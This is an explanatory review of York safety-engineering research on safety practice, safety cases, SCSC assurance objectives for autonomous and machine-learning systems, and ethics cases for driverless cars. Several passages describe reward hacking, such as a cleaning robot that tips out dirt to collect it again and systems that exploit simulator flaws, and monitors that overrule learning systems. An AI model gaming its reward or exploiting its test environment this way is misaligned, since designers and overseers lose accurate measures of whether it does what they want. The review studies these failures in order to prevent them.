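*Understanding safety engineering practice* (Osborne, Hawkins and colleagues, 2024) starts from the commitment to describe work before changing it. Matt Osborne devised the method, Richard Hawkins and Nicholson supervised, and Alexander reviewed and edited the paper. They suspected that many attempts to improve safety practice fail because they address the wrong problem. For example, a checklist helps engineers follow a procedure but does not help if the procedure is wrong.

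They distinguish four forms of practice: as desired, which is what a project wants its safety work to achieve; as required by a published standard; as required by a company's own procedures; and as observed. The analyst draws a diagram of each, showing every activity with its inputs, outputs, timing, methods and people. The analyst then compares all six pairs of diagrams and colours each link green, amber or red for full, partial or no agreement. Describing practice as observed calls for long, independent observation of engineers at work. Interviews are cheaper, but they yield practice "as disclosed", which may differ from practice as observed.

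The comparisons allow for the possibility that engineers who depart from the written procedure are improving on it. An audit against the procedure would count every departure as a failure, but comparing engineers' practice directly with the project's aims could show that they have repaired a gap in the procedure.

The example was safety-critical software for a UK military aircraft. The project took York's 4+1 principles as its desired practice and ARP 4754A, a set of aerospace guidelines, as its published standard. The first principle is that developers must define safety requirements to address the software's contribution to hazards. Osborne and his co-authors turned it into seven criteria, such as a clear description of the software and a list of the hazards it may contribute to. ARP 4754A fully met only one, a description of the setting in which the system would operate.

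Some of the gaps were quite basic. The guidelines mention a system description as an input to later checks, but no activity produces one. They discuss candidate designs but include no step for approving the final one. Osborne and colleagues also found no clear link between hazards and safety requirements at any level of the design.

The paper compares the desired model with the published standard and reports no observations of engineers. Companies may fill the gaps in the standard with their own procedures, and it may be reasonable for the standard to leave some gaps to them. The principles used to judge the standard also came from York, where Hawkins had helped to write them. A poor match shows that the standard does not spell out what the principles require, but it does not show that companies following the standard build unsafe software. The team had begun applying the remaining steps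 with practitioners and planned to publish those results separately.

### The evidence for safety cases

Three years earlier, Alexander had made the same criticism of safety cases, one of York's specialities. In *Safety Cases: An Impending Crisis?*, a paper for a February 2021 symposium, Habli, Alexander and Hawkins found only weak evidence that safety cases do any good. The most relevant review, by Rinehart and others for NASA, relied on published literature and interviews. Reports of large projects that had used safety cases successfully were little more than detailed anecdotes.

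Critics had meanwhile raised credible objections to safety cases. Leveson warned of confirmation bias, since people who set out to argue that a system is safe may overlook signs that it isn't. Others thought that detailed standards for each industry would be a better use of the money. The three York researchers feared that without good evidence the field risked a "crisis of legitimacy", and that industry might adopt new methods that made practice worse. They did not conclude that safety cases fail.

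Their remedy begins with theories of how a safety case is supposed to work. The claim that engineers who write safety cases understand risk better leaves out the steps between the two. A "process theory" would include them. For example, writing the argument might expose a contradiction, which the safety engineer reports to the designer, who then changes the system. A researcher can look for each step in a working company, and might find that designers listen only to safety engineers they respect.

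Habli and colleagues wanted researchers to compare rival theories, including some unfavourable to safety cases. They argued that testing against the assumption that safety cases have no effect would be pointless, because a safety case at least costs money that could have paid for other safety work.

They sketched a study of aircraft software that would compare a structured safety case with a detailed hazard log and with the records that an existing software standard requires. Researchers would use surveys, interviews and observation to learn whether engineers gained a better understanding of how software failures contribute to hazards, and would then count safety events caused by software over five years of operation. One hypothesis was that a more rigorous argument would make little difference for a conventional wheel-braking system but would reduce such events for a drone that taxis by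 itself.

The study was only a proposal. Its authors doubted that industry would pay for it and thought observational case studies would be more practical. The study's final measure also depends on rare events, and five years may bring too few of them to distinguish the three approaches. Case studies could at least test the intermediate steps.

York researchers have continued to develop safety cases. In *Developing Compelling Safety Cases*, Hawkins (2025) proposed a method that addresses confirmation bias, safety cases written after the fact and those produced only as paperwork. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) joined a debate about using safety cases for frontier AI, the most advanced general-purpose systems. According to the 2021 paper, anyone who proposes a new approach should explain what need it meets, how it should work and how to evaluate it.

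## Guidance and arguments on the safety of autonomous systems

Alexander has also worked with engineers from industry on what developers should have to show before they put an autonomous system into use. He did much of this work through the Safety of Autonomous Systems Working Group (SASWG), part of the Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC), a UK professional body. He chaired the group and wrote its terms of reference, *SCSC Autonomous Systems Safety Working Group* (Alexander, 2018).

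According to the group's terms, existing standards and practices did not adequately cover autonomous systems. Cars, drones and medical devices follow different standards, but many of their underlying difficulties looked similar, so one set of guidance might help them all. Anyone could join the group, which planned to meet three or four times a year, publish an annual update, and continue until formal standards were adequate.

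Some members had seen earlier initiatives fail, often because they were too complex or vague. The group therefore decided to work from examples, leave ordinary safety engineering to existing standards, and avoid arguing about the difference between "autonomous" and "automatic". It would state what a system must achieve and let developers choose how.

### Which problems looked soluble in 2018

*The State of Solutions for Autonomous Systems Safety* (2018) set out the group's early view of the field. Alexander wrote it on the group's behalf with Rob Ashmore of Dstl, the UK government's defence laboratory, and Andrew Banks of the engineering firm Frazer-Nash. They sorted problems into those close to being solved, those with no clear route to a solution, and those that might have no solution.

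Their example is a medical imaging system in which a neural network reads a patient's scan and chooses one of three results: take another image, start treatment, or give the all-clear. The network stops learning before it enters service, so the same image always gets the same result. None of the three results is safe by default. The treatment can have serious side effects, and even taking another image worries a healthy patient and delays treatment for a sick one. They admitted that the example was unrealistically simple, but argued that if engineers could not show that this system was safe, they would have little chance of doing so for driverless cars.

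They thought engineers were close to being able to check whether the images in daily use resemble those used to develop the network. A mismatch, called distribution shift, can arise in three ways:

- The images change, for example because the hospital buys a new scanner.
- The mix of correct answers changes, for example because the disease becomes more common.
- The correct answer for a given image changes, for example because doctors start treating milder cases.

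Methods for detecting each type existed, but nobody had settled how to use them well enough for a safety-critical system. The three put "advisory" systems in the same category. A developer may argue that the network only advises a doctor, but this is true only if the doctor can check the advice independently and the hospital does not automatically blame a doctor who rejects the advice when the patient later comes to harm. The three doubted that solving only the problems in this category would be enough to deploy anything significant safely.

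The group saw no clear way to validate what a network has learned. A separate team should test it on separate data, but nobody knew how separate the team and data had to be. Old patient records could show whether a patient given the all-clear later needed treatment. However, the tests should also include images corrupted by a faulty scanner, and it may be hard to establish the right answer for those. The group also knew of no accepted list of typical machine learning errors to check for. Other problems in this category were how to return control to a human driver in an emergency and how to measure the thoroughness of testing. They mentioned situation coverage as one possible measure of thoroughness.

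The problems that might have no solution included systems that keep learning while in use. Here, Alexander and colleagues drew on *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper by Dario Amodei and others, for a list of ways such systems can fail:

- The learned behaviour has harmful side effects.
- The system finds a way to score well without doing what its designers wanted, which is called reward hacking. For instance, a cleaning robot that earns points for collecting dirt might tip the dirt out and collect it again.
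- The system needs more human supervision than is practical.
- The system does something dangerous while trying out new actions.
- The inputs or the required outputs change, and behaviour that was safe becomes unsafe.

They thought this list leaned towards reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards, and used a very broad definition of "safety". They were concerned that learning during use makes these failures worse. If a network learns a harmful side effect in the laboratory, engineers have a chance to find and fix it before release, but a system that learns during use can acquire the same fault after its last test. They found few compelling solutions among those that Amodei and his co-authors discussed, and none that were ready for general engineering use. A conventional program could monitor the learning system and overrule it, but a monitor strict enough to guarantee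 safety might leave the system too little freedom to be useful.

They also returned to a problem from Alexander's doctoral work. Cars from competing manufacturers might each be safe alone but dangerous together, much as simple trading programs have caused sudden crashes in financial markets. A central authority could simulate all the designs together, but it would have to keep up with every software update. It would also have to decide which manufacturer must change its cars when two designs conflict, without favouring the one that reached the market first.

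### Three proposals the group rejected

Alexander and colleagues rejected a popular proposal to prove statistically that driverless cars are safe by driving them enough miles on the road. They thought the approach plausible in theory but invalid in practice. A crash rate describes the whole car and cannot be traced to parts of its design, so they argued that any change to the car invalidates all the evidence. Most miles are also uneventful, while safety depends heavily on how the car behaves in rare emergencies.

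This argument is stronger for rarer accidents. Suppose a regulator wants 95% confidence that a car causes fewer than one death per 100 million miles. The cars would have to cover about 300 million miles without a death, because a car that only just failed the standard would have a 5% chance (e⁻³) of going that far without one. A fleet that drives two million miles a week would need almost three years, and its owner would probably update the software many times before then. For a type of crash with a limit of one per million miles, the same fleet would need less than two weeks. Mileage can therefore be good evidence about common crashes long before it is good evidence about deaths, and the argument weakens as fleets grow.

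The point about uneventful miles is weaker than it seems. If the cars drive where and when they will normally operate, they meet emergencies about as often as they will in service, so the crash rate already reflects how often emergencies occur. However, an overall rate can hide a serious weakness in one rare situation, and it may not apply to a new city.

The claim that any change invalidates all the evidence also seems too strong, since a new label on the dashboard is unlikely to affect how a car brakes. The group later took a milder view in the third version of its guidance (SCSC, 2022). It accepted that tests of one version of an algorithm can give some confidence in the next, though less with each new version, and suggested rerunning a minimum set of tests after every update.

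The second proposal was to rely on a system's explanations of its decisions. The three agreed that an explanation of why the network sent a particular patient for treatment could help its developers or an accident investigator. But nobody could read explanations from enough different situations to be confident in the system's overall behaviour.

Others suggested examining machines the way society examines people, with training courses and tests. A driving test can be short because the examiner assumes that someone who stops at several stop signs will also stop at one with a sticker on it. This is again the uniformity hypothesis, which is reasonable for people because examiners know roughly how people apply what they have learned to new cases. Neural networks generalise differently, and researchers had already fooled image recognition systems with small stickers on road signs. The three concluded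 that machines would at least need radically different examinations, and that the approach might not work at all.

### The safety assurance objectives

The group published the first version of its guidance, *Safety Assurance Objectives for Autonomous Systems* (SCSC, 2019), in February 2019. It contained a small set of objectives for the algorithm and the software and hardware that run it. The second version, *Safety Assurance Objectives for Autonomous Systems V2* (SCSC, 2020), was meant for systems in any industry, with a focus on those that use machine learning. It also covered the rest of the system, and the third version kept the same three levels. The third version has 44 objectives:

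| Level | Main concern | Objectives | Example from a diagnosis system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computation | Preventing faults in the step from input to output | 19 | Classifying an image as benign or malignant |
| Autonomy architecture | Tolerating faults when they occur | 11 | Checking that the image is intact, or using several classifiers |
| Platform | Deciding what the whole system should and should not do | 14 | The complete diagnosis application |

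Each objective comes with a discussion of why it matters and examples of how to meet it. Developers may use other methods, but the group expects them to provide evidence that they have met every objective, or to justify giving one only superficial attention. A less critical system needs less evidence, but every objective still applies.

Objective COM1-4, for example, requires developers to protect against the harmful effects of distribution shift. For the imaging system, they would consider each way the data might change and choose a statistical test to detect it. They would then make the test sensitive enough to catch real changes, but not so sensitive that it keeps raising false alarms about ordinary scans.

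Objective ARC1-2, at the architecture level, also requires the system to tolerate inputs that do not match its training, perhaps by passing the scan to a doctor. At the platform level, PLT1-6 requires monitoring in service, and the group suggests keeping a selection of real inputs so that engineers can look for gradual changes.

In 2018, Alexander and colleagues set a simple standard for this problem, that the data in use should be statistically indistinguishable from the development data. The group had placed the problem among the easiest, but it was still hard to define precisely, and by 2022 they thought that such a comparison could mislead. Developers often add extra examples of rare conditions to the training data on purpose, so a mismatch may be harmless. Data can also match despite an important difference. If the sign of every number in the set −2, −1, 1, 2 is reversed, a statistical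 test finds no change in the set, but each reading now means the opposite. SCSC left developers to choose a suitable test and justify it.

Reward hacking, which the 2018 paper had discussed as possibly insoluble, also became part of an ordinary objective. COM2-3 requires developers to measure an algorithm's performance objectively. For reinforcement learning, SCSC warned that the reward must leave no loopholes, and that a system trained in a simulator may learn to exploit the simulator's flaws. Developers could train the system in one simulator and evaluate it in another, but two simulators would be expensive and their results might be hard to compare. The objective makes developers responsible for dealing with reward hacking, but they may not have a reliable way to do so.

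Some objectives are very general. The full text of COM2-6 is "The test environment is appropriate." The group used words like "appropriate" so that the guidance would suit many industries, and expects developers to explain what they mean by them. Such wording is reasonable for a document that covers both cars and hospital software, but it gives a regulator little help in rejecting a weak explanation.

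The group acknowledged that it had little evidence that the guidance works. Several projects had used the second version, and their experience led the group to clarify one objective and delete another. The group also compared its objectives with other guidance, including material from the AAIP. Such comparisons can reveal missing topics, but not whether meeting the objectives makes a system safer. In the third version, SCSC said that the objectives were not yet "proven through use" and had more support from theory than from practice. The University of York later recommended the third version as complementary reading in its own guidance on autonomous systems. This is only a modest endorsement, since Alexander, Richard Hawkins and other York staff had contributed to that version.

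A large group produced the objectives, and Alexander's own contribution is unclear. York's research repository lists him first among the 18 names on the 2020 version, but the names are in alphabetical order. According to the third version, contributors do not necessarily agree with all of it.

A fourth version, *Safety Assurance Objectives for Autonomous Systems V4* (SCSC, 2024), appeared in February 2024. That year the club also started a Safe AI Working Group, led by Alan Simpson of the engineering firm Ebeni, to build on the SASWG's work. The May 2025 issue of the club's newsletter, *Safety Systems* (SCSC, 2025), named Philippa Ryan as the SASWG's contact and listed no guidance from either group later than the fourth version.

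### Ethics as part of the safety argument

The SASWG decided to consider ethics only where it affects safety, and not to adopt any particular ethical system. Alexander developed this part of the work with another member, Catherine Menon of the University of Hertfordshire. They proposed arguing for the ethics of a driverless car in much the same way as for its safety, first in *A Safety-Case Approach for Ethical Considerations for Autonomous Vehicles* (Menon and Alexander, 2017). They presented the next paper, *Ethics and the safety of autonomous systems* (Menon and Alexander, 2018), as a summary of the group's position.

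Menon and Alexander were concerned with risk transfer, in which a design reduces total harm but moves some of the risk from one group of people to another. They imagined a car that has fewer collisions than a human driver but always hits the smaller pedestrian when it cannot avoid hitting someone. Risk transfer concerned them more than the trolley problem, a thought experiment that often comes up in discussions of driverless cars and asks whether to divert a runaway vehicle so that it kills one person instead of several.

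For example, suppose human drivers in a city kill 40 smaller and 60 larger pedestrians a year, and the new cars would kill 60 smaller pedestrians and no larger ones. Total deaths would fall from 100 to 60, but deaths among smaller pedestrians would rise by half. These pedestrians have not agreed to the extra risk and probably do not know about the rule that causes it. Menon and Alexander argued that developers must explicitly justify such a transfer even when the total risk falls. They also thought the public might judge the developers more strictly than a human driver, who has to react in an instant.

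Their solution was an "ethics case", a structured argument that refers to the safety case where the two overlap. Its main claim is that the system's behaviour is ethically appropriate for its intended use. To support this, the developers argue that:

- they followed professional codes of conduct
- they adequately specified the system's ethical rules, which fit the law and social norms where it will operate
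- they carried the rules through into the design
- the system behaves as the rules require
- they found any conflicts between the rules and the system's behaviour, and reduced them as far as reasonably practicable

Under the third claim, developers must state how they balance one risk against another. One approach, "fairness in improvement", reduces each risk by a similar amount. In the pedestrian example, it might prevent 20 deaths in each group, leaving 20 smaller and 40 larger pedestrians dead. "Fairness in outcome" aims for similar remaining risks, which might mean 30 deaths in each group. Both designs result in 60 deaths, as does the car that always hits the smaller person, so the three designs cannot be ranked by lives saved.

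*A Safety-Case Approach to the Ethics of Autonomous Vehicles* (Menon and Alexander, 2019) developed the proposal into a process for turning ethical principles into design decisions. An ethics case might make developers state a choice that would otherwise stay hidden in the software. Menon and Alexander suggested that certification of a car might include an explanation of its ethical behaviour. But the proposal is modelled on safety cases, and Alexander and his York colleagues later found little evidence for the benefits of safety cases.

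The main difficulty, which Menon and Alexander acknowledged, is that people disagree about which rules are right, and the right rules may vary between countries and between uses such as medicine and war. Developers can use an ethics case to show that a car follows its stated rules, but they must also argue that those rules fit local norms, which is hard where the public is divided.
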